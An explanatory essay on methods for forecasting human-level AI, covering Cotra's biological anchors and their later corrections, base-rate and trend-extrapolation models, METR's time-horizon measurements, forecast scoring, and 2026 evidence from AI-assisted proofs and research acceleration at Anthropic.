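Exponential: 2ᵗ
S-curve: K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2⁻ᵗ)

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 10,000 | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 |
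|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, nobody could tell these curves apart after six years. Nine years later, the highest is 34 times the lowest. The percentage by which an S-curve is below the exponential is about the same as the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of its ceiling it is about 10% lower. The gap is therefore clear only when the ceiling is fairly near.

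Early data can't show where growth will level off either, and Modis himself misjudged it. In 2005 he fitted S-curves to internet use and concluded that the boom was nearly over. About one person in six was online at the time, compared with about three in four by 2025.

Modis and Kurzweil agree that individual technologies level off, but they disagree about whether a new one will always replace them. Fitting a curve to past data can't show which of them is right. Bostrom, who was more cautious than Kurzweil, thought the trend in computer speed had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. After that, forecasters would have to consider what engineers could physically build.

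### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Developers of neural networks also have to train them, which takes far more computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the year when a developer could afford enough training in her report *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*.

The report is about "transformative AI" rather than human-level AI. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

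Cotra drew on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. Most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

**Training.** Nobody knows what corresponds to "training" a brain, so Cotra used six hypotheses, which she called anchors. A summary by Epoch AI gives their medians and the weight she put on each:

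| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
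| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years, which is a billion seconds. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a tiny worm.

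The three horizon anchors depend on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the network has improved it. This is almost immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. The second network would therefore need far more computation to learn from the same number of results. Cotra considered this delay her largest source of uncertainty.

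**Affordability.** The anchors describe training with the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Taking two and a half years for the methods, yearly growth in "effective computation" (what developers can afford, adjusted for better methods) is

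1.32 (methods) × 1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) ≈ 2.5

Cotra's combined estimates gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chance in the first few years, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated it later, because researchers would have found other ways to build it by then.

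Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the probabilities to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved ten years earlier, to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). The shift came partly from surprisingly fast progress in AI, but also from her lower bar for what counts as transformative and her new view that training with quick feedback might be enough.

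### Does the brain's computation tell us anything?

Yudkowsky agrees that human-level AI is possible and expects that people will build it. He thinks "AGI eventually" is one of the rare things about the future that anyone can predict. But in his 2021 essay, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, Yudkowsky argues that no estimate of the brain can supply the date, which depends on:

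1. how much computing power is available, which people can measure and extrapolate;
2. how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
3. how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

As knowledge grows, the computing power required for AGI falls, while the computing power available rises. At some point the available power must reach the required level, so AGI gets built. But a forecaster who can estimate only one of these trends can't say when that will happen.

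Yudkowsky argues that we can't predict when AGI will arrive from estimates of the brain's computing power, because a brain and an AI use computation in completely different ways. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He also thinks a well-designed mind could need far less computation than a brain, because neurons are slow and must make up for it by working in parallel. He adds that if matching an animal's computing power were enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should have rivalled a spider's vision and agility.

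The 20-watt comparison is not entirely fair. Researchers have found that AI systems improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computation, but nobody has found a similar pattern for using more electricity without doing more computing.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended the focus on computation. He argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power probably explains more of the progress. Chess partly supports this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. But he added that programs from 1995 could not reach the standard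 of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware. So whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the level of play, and nobody knows which case applies to human-level AI.

Another defence is that the calculation gives a rough latest date rather than a best guess. Training one gigantic network is a brute-force method, as Epoch AI points out, so if it would work by 2050, somebody will probably find a more efficient way sooner. This answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism, since his reasons for expecting AI to need less computation than a brain would only make the date earlier. But the date is a limit only if brute force works at all, and facts about the brain can't guarantee that.

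### What happened to the inputs

Five years of data let forecasters check Cotra's assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements to check a later version of Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Altogether, the computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year. Their large error was about methods, which became about 3 times more efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times they expected. Effective computation, which combines the growth in computation with the gains in efficiency, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected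 in effective computation at 3.6-fold.

Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of programs that label photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early network fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because labelling photographs is a narrow task that researchers could work on directly. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

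A simplified calculation shows how much it matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. If effective computation multiplies by g every year, it reaches a target C after

log₁₀(C / 10²³) / log₁₀(g) years

| Anchor | Reached at 2.5-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
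| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

Changing only the efficiency figure, from 1.3 to 3, moves the medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2035. The later dates in the last column are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing so much faster than the economy. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's full model, the model's estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

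Cotra had let readers change the inputs, but her own distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed this partly to the model's use of single fixed values for how fast prices and methods would improve, which meant that uncertainty about them didn't widen the range of dates.

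Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. Alexander writes that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, and that progress had come mostly from scaling up existing methods. But Yudkowsky also argued that dates around 2050 were too late, because either existing methods would succeed sooner or researchers would find better ones, and on present evidence that looks right.

### What the corrected date still assumes

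Forecasters can measure prices, spending and the computation used in training. They can also measure efficiency, but only on tasks AI systems already do, so they have to assume that the gains carry over to tasks no system can do yet. Biological estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of about 10,000.

The anchors are assumptions. No measurement shows that a network trained with 3 × 10³⁴ operations would transform the economy, and Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgement. Alexander finds that the model's date barely changes if he drops every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days. The choice among anchors therefore matters less, but all of them could be wrong.

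Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, can be tested so far. If the growth figures are right, effective computation passed it around 2025, yet the world economy is nowhere near doubling every two and a half years. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already thought unlikely. At the same pace, effective computation would pass the short-horizon anchor around 2029, which will be a more serious test.

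*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that an estimate with so many caveats should have stayed private. A model with this many adjustable inputs can drift towards a date that sounds reasonable without anyone intending it. But because Cotra published each input separately, other people could find the one that was furthest off and replace it, which they couldn't do with Simon's twenty-year prediction.

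Cotra now works at METR, a research group that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In January 2026 she forecast how capable AI would become at software engineering by the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that within about two months those forecasts felt "much too conservative".

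## How does a forecaster turn observed progress into a probability?

Cotra made her forecasts for the end of 2026 by looking at what AI systems could already do and how fast they had been improving, then giving a range for where they would be by December. She did not need an estimate of the brain. Other forecasters count how long people have tried without success, or pool many people's opinions. Each method gives a probability that someone can later score, and each can go wrong in a different way.

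### Base rates

A forecaster who knows nothing about how AI works can still count the years of research that have passed without human-level AI. The field is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes the count 70 years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which turns a count like this into a probability.

Suppose that every year of research has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. Laplace's starting point is to treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that the first n years all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

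∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance that the first n + m years all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next m years fail, given that the first n did:

P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

P(success in the next m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

With 70 years of failure behind us, the chance of human-level AI in the next 10 years is 10/81, or about 12%.

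The rule gives absurd results at the start of a project. In 1956, when n was 0, it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%. Today's figure barely depends on the unit (counting months gives 12.5%), but it is still based on the rule's optimistic assumption about the first year. Someone who thought in 1956 that success was unlikely in any given year should give a lower figure now.

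Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, set out to repair this. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In his version, a forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, how quickly failures should lower that chance, when the serious effort began, and what counts as one attempt. If the chance in the first year is 1/N and the other choices match Laplace's, the formula becomes

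P(success in the next m years) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Larger values of N give much lower forecasts for the ten years from 2026:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success in the next 10 years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He based these on comparisons between AGI and several kinds of project. One kind was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Survivorship bias affects this list too, because unfinished projects have no completion time. Davidson called all his comparisons fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

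With a central estimate as low as 1/300, seventy years of failure to build AGI change the forecast surprisingly little, lowering the chance for the next year only to 1/370. Under Laplace's rule, the same seventy years lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. A low forecast in Davidson's model therefore comes mostly from the belief that the problem was always likely to take centuries.

The probability also depends on what counts as an attempt. A year in which thousands of researchers work on AI should arguably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried counting each fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems, as one attempt. Both were growing fast, so the years ahead would contain more attempts. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was 4% when he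 counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. He gave each of these a weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

None of these figures reflects what AI systems can do. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person would give the same probability today if ELIZA were still the best chatbot. Davidson acknowledged this, and in 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. Evidence about what AI can do has since moved him the other way. After METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic,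 Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized" and that he now expected AI research to be fully automated sooner.

A forecaster can use odds to combine a base rate with evidence from recent progress. Laplace's 10/81 is the same as odds of 10 to 71. Suppose the forecaster thinks the progress of the last few years was four times as likely if human-level AI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. Multiplying by four gives odds of 40 to 71, which is a probability of 36%. If the forecaster instead thinks the progress was equally likely either way, the probability stays at 12%. The forecaster has to estimate this factor separately, because it can't be derived from the count of years behind the base rate.

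### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also predict future progress by assuming that a measured trend will continue. Some trends show much more improvement than others. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. A solar panel cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Would a forecaster in the middle of that period have been right to expect solar power to keep getting cheaper?

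Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this kind of question for 53 technologies at once. They assumed that the cost of each technology follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, the drift μ is its average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock that differs from year to year. Because yₜ is a logarithm, a constant drift is a constant percentage change in cost, so costs would fall exponentially without the shocks.

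The more familiar approach is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of cost and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. In a random walk the shocks last, so if a factory finds a cheaper process one year, every later year starts from the lower cost. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the logarithm of the latest cost and added τ times its average yearly change in the recent past.

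Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. One is that the future shocks add up, and their combined variance grows in proportion to τ. The other is that the forecaster has only estimated the drift. An error in the drift repeats every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with τ². If the estimate uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

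(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this gives the typical size of the error:

| Years ahead | Typical error using 5 yearly changes | Typical error using 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar panels, a typical yearly shock was about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 15%. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3, and one based on sixteen would be wrong by a factor of about 1.9.

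Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. For each technology and each possible starting year, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast the cost in every later year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for products as different as transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

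The errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year making another more likely. When Farmer and Lafond added this pattern to the model, its ranges matched the real errors well. More than about eleven years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data at that distance.

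They then forecast that solar panels would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They based the 5% on how often similar forecasts had failed.

For their test, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which nobody could have had at the time of the forecasts. The test therefore measures how well trends continue among technologies that improved over the long run, and is weaker evidence about whether a technology that has started to improve, such as AI, will keep improving.

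They also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell the fastest in the collection, by more than half in a typical year, and also had the largest shocks. If AI behaves the same way, its rapid improvement is a reason to give wider forecast ranges.

A forecaster might check a trend over time against another trend, such as how cost falls as factories produce more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on past technologies and found that when one overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Two forecasts that agree can therefore both be wrong, and the same could be true of AI forecasts that extrapolate progress separately from calendar time and from computing power.

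### Time horizons

AI ability has no natural unit like the dollars per watt used for solar panels, and most benchmarks make poor trend lines because scores can't go above 100%. METR avoids both problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people to complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. Most attended leading universities, and they have about five years' experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean would be two hours. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses experts' estimates for those.

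AI agents (models with tools for running code and acting over many steps) then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve for each agent:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of one half.

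A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

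Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. But the tasks were becoming too easy for later models. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's results on new and longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

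Suppose a forecaster takes a work week as 40 hours and wants to know when the time horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 7.4 months, until July 2027. If the doubling time returns to seven months, it takes about 14 months, until early 2028.

A forecaster can turn these dates into probabilities by estimating how likely each rate of progress is. They might give a 50% chance that the fast rate continues, a 30% chance that progress returns to the slower rate, and a 20% chance that it stalls before the time horizon reaches a month. The probability of a month-long time horizon would then be 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. These percentages are invented, but any probability based on a trend depends on a similar judgement about whether the trend will last.

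Cotra's forecast is a real example. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her central estimate to 24 hours and gave a 60% probability to a range of 15 to 40 hours. In February METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, which led her to write *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The measurement's 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for changing her mind. A 40-hour time horizon in November would be at the top of her original range, though on a different set of tasks.

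**How much the starting figure matters.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less secure. If METR's human times are all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, the time horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3. The choice of a 50% success rate matters too. If b in the formula were 0.8, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% time horizon of only 7.1 hours. The dates change less than one might expect:

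| Starting time horizon | Months to reach 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to reach 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7.4 | 14 |
| 17 hours (40 divided by 2.3) | 12 | 23 |
| 7.1 hours (80% success, if b is 0.8) | 16 | 32 |

Exponential growth quickly makes up for an error in the starting figure, as it did for Bostrom's estimates of the brain, but it also makes the forecast depend heavily on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one.

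Each doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth came from crossing this easy range. Nobody knows whether there is another easy range, or an unusually hard one, between 40 and 167 hours.

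An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the large gap between what agents can do half the time and what they can do 80% of the time, and the gap is even larger for higher standards. With b at 0.8, a 40-hour time horizon at 50% success would correspond to about eight minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates.

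The tasks are also mostly software tasks. METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the time horizon for some other kind of work is a hundred times shorter but doubles just as fast, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 3.6 months each. If it doubles more slowly, the gap widens. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

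METR's main tasks have complete instructions and answers that a computer can check. They resemble work that a new employee or freelancer could do, rather than the work of someone who has known a project for years. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which depends more on judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

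Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work. METR's tests may show AI completing month-long tasks well before 2030, but that would confirm only the trend. It would take a separate test to show whether the results carry over to real work.

### Collected judgement

People can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a shortage of chips, a new law or a rumour that the next model is disappointing. Forecasters collect people's judgements in several ways. A survey asks many experts the same questions, usually once. Some projects recruit trained forecasters, who have practised on questions with known answers and have a record of accuracy. On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it as news arrives, and the platform scores everyone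 once the answer is known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%.

Two common measures of such forecasts are calibration and the Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The Brier score is the average of a forecaster's squared errors, so lower scores are better.

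Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben and Carla pick the same five events as likely, and four of those happen, along with one of the other five. Ben gives the likely events 80% and the unlikely ones 20%. Carla gives them 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 10 × 0.25 / 10 | 0.25 |
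| Ben | Yes | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.16 |
| Carla | No | (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are likely. Carla knows exactly as much as Ben but scores worse because she is overconfident. A good forecaster has to separate likely events from unlikely ones and be honest about the remaining doubt.

The Brier score rewards that honesty. If someone believes that an event has a 70% chance and states a probability q, the score they should expect is

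0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

This has a minimum of 0.21, when q is 0.7. A forecast of 100% would raise it to 0.30, and one of 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Pooling forecasts usually helps. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared-error scores, where lower is better, are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. Under this rule, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because high and low forecasts partly offset each other.

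But errors in the same direction don't cancel. Farmer and Lafond point out that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, for example, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, and asking more people from the same industry would not have helped.

An average forecast can hide disagreement. If half of a group of experts gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Someone who sees only the average might think the experts are unsure, when they are confident but disagree.

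The main weakness of a forecaster's track record as evidence about human-level AI is that it covers only questions that have been settled. Checking calibration takes many such questions. If 20 events each have a 70% chance, 14 will happen on average, but 12 or 16 would be ordinary, so 20 questions can't distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a mildly overconfident one. Questions about next year's benchmark scores can provide enough answers within a few years, but a question about human-level AI by 2050 provides only one, which may not come until 2050. A forecaster who is excellent at the short-term questions may have no special skill at the long-term one, and nobody will have a large enough sample to find out.

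### From the measurement to human-level AI

All these methods assume that what people measured bears on human-level AI and that the past pattern will hold, and the data can't establish either assumption.

Farmer and Lafond came closest to testing whether patterns hold, since they checked thousands of old forecasts. But those forecasts were about the costs of existing products, such as solar panels, not about whether a technology would become something different. AI progress could also depart from its trend in either direction. It may slow when spending on training stops growing so fast, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. METR has estimated that something like this has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

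Whether the measurement is relevant can matter even more. Suppose that two forecasters agree on an 80% chance that the time horizon for software tasks will reach a month by the end of 2028. The first thinks that human-level AI would then have a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, against 10% if the time horizon falls short. Her probability for 2035 is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The second forecaster thinks that long software tasks have little to do with most human work, and puts the same chances at 5% and 1%. His probability is 4.2%. Even if METR measured the time horizon without error, the two forecasters' probabilities would still differ by a factor of ten, because they disagree about how much else a machine that can finish a month-long software project is likely to be able to do.

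## How much does AI's progress so far show about human-level ability?

By late 2026, AI had helped solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and it was speeding up research at one of the companies that build it. These results are the strongest evidence for people whose optimism rests on AI's progress. How strongly they support a belief in human-level AI depends on whether the abilities behind them extend to other kinds of work.

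### Open problems in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x with an error smaller than

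√x × ln(x) / 25.1

for every x above 2,657. There are about 455 million primes below ten billion, and the formula can be off by at most about 92,000. (It is actually off by 3,104.)

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier variant, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that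 all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

In this case, the system could not have seen the answer beforehand because nobody had it, and a proof checker did the grading, which rules out carelessness. Most AI test results are open to doubt on both points.

It is less clear how much Claude contributed to the achievement. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. According to Anthropic, Claude had failed when asked to resolve the hypothesis three months earlier, though the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros. The later success could reflect a better model, more computation or Alpöge's guidance. A forecaster would want to know which, because only the first two suggest that AI could soon do such work without an expert.

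The other famous result of the autumn also has human ideas behind it. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). This means AI has shown more ability to finish a line of research than to begin one, though the result is no less impressive, since human mathematicians also build on each other's programmes.

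Judging AI by announced proofs is also prone to survivorship bias. The failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is one of the few failures a company has described in public. One success shows that a machine can do something, but estimating how often it succeeds requires a record of all the attempts, including the failures.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR measured how quickly AI is improving at Anthropic, where Alpöge works. METR staff spent eleven weeks there for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

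The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. An index of this kind gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

fits the actual scores as closely as possible. The number a describes how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. Hard benchmarks separate strong models and easy ones separate weak models, so the index can compare models from different years even if they have few tests in common.

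Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The choice of models also affects how progress looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

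Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period includes most of that faster progress, so the doubling is relative to a pace that had already increased.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on both points.

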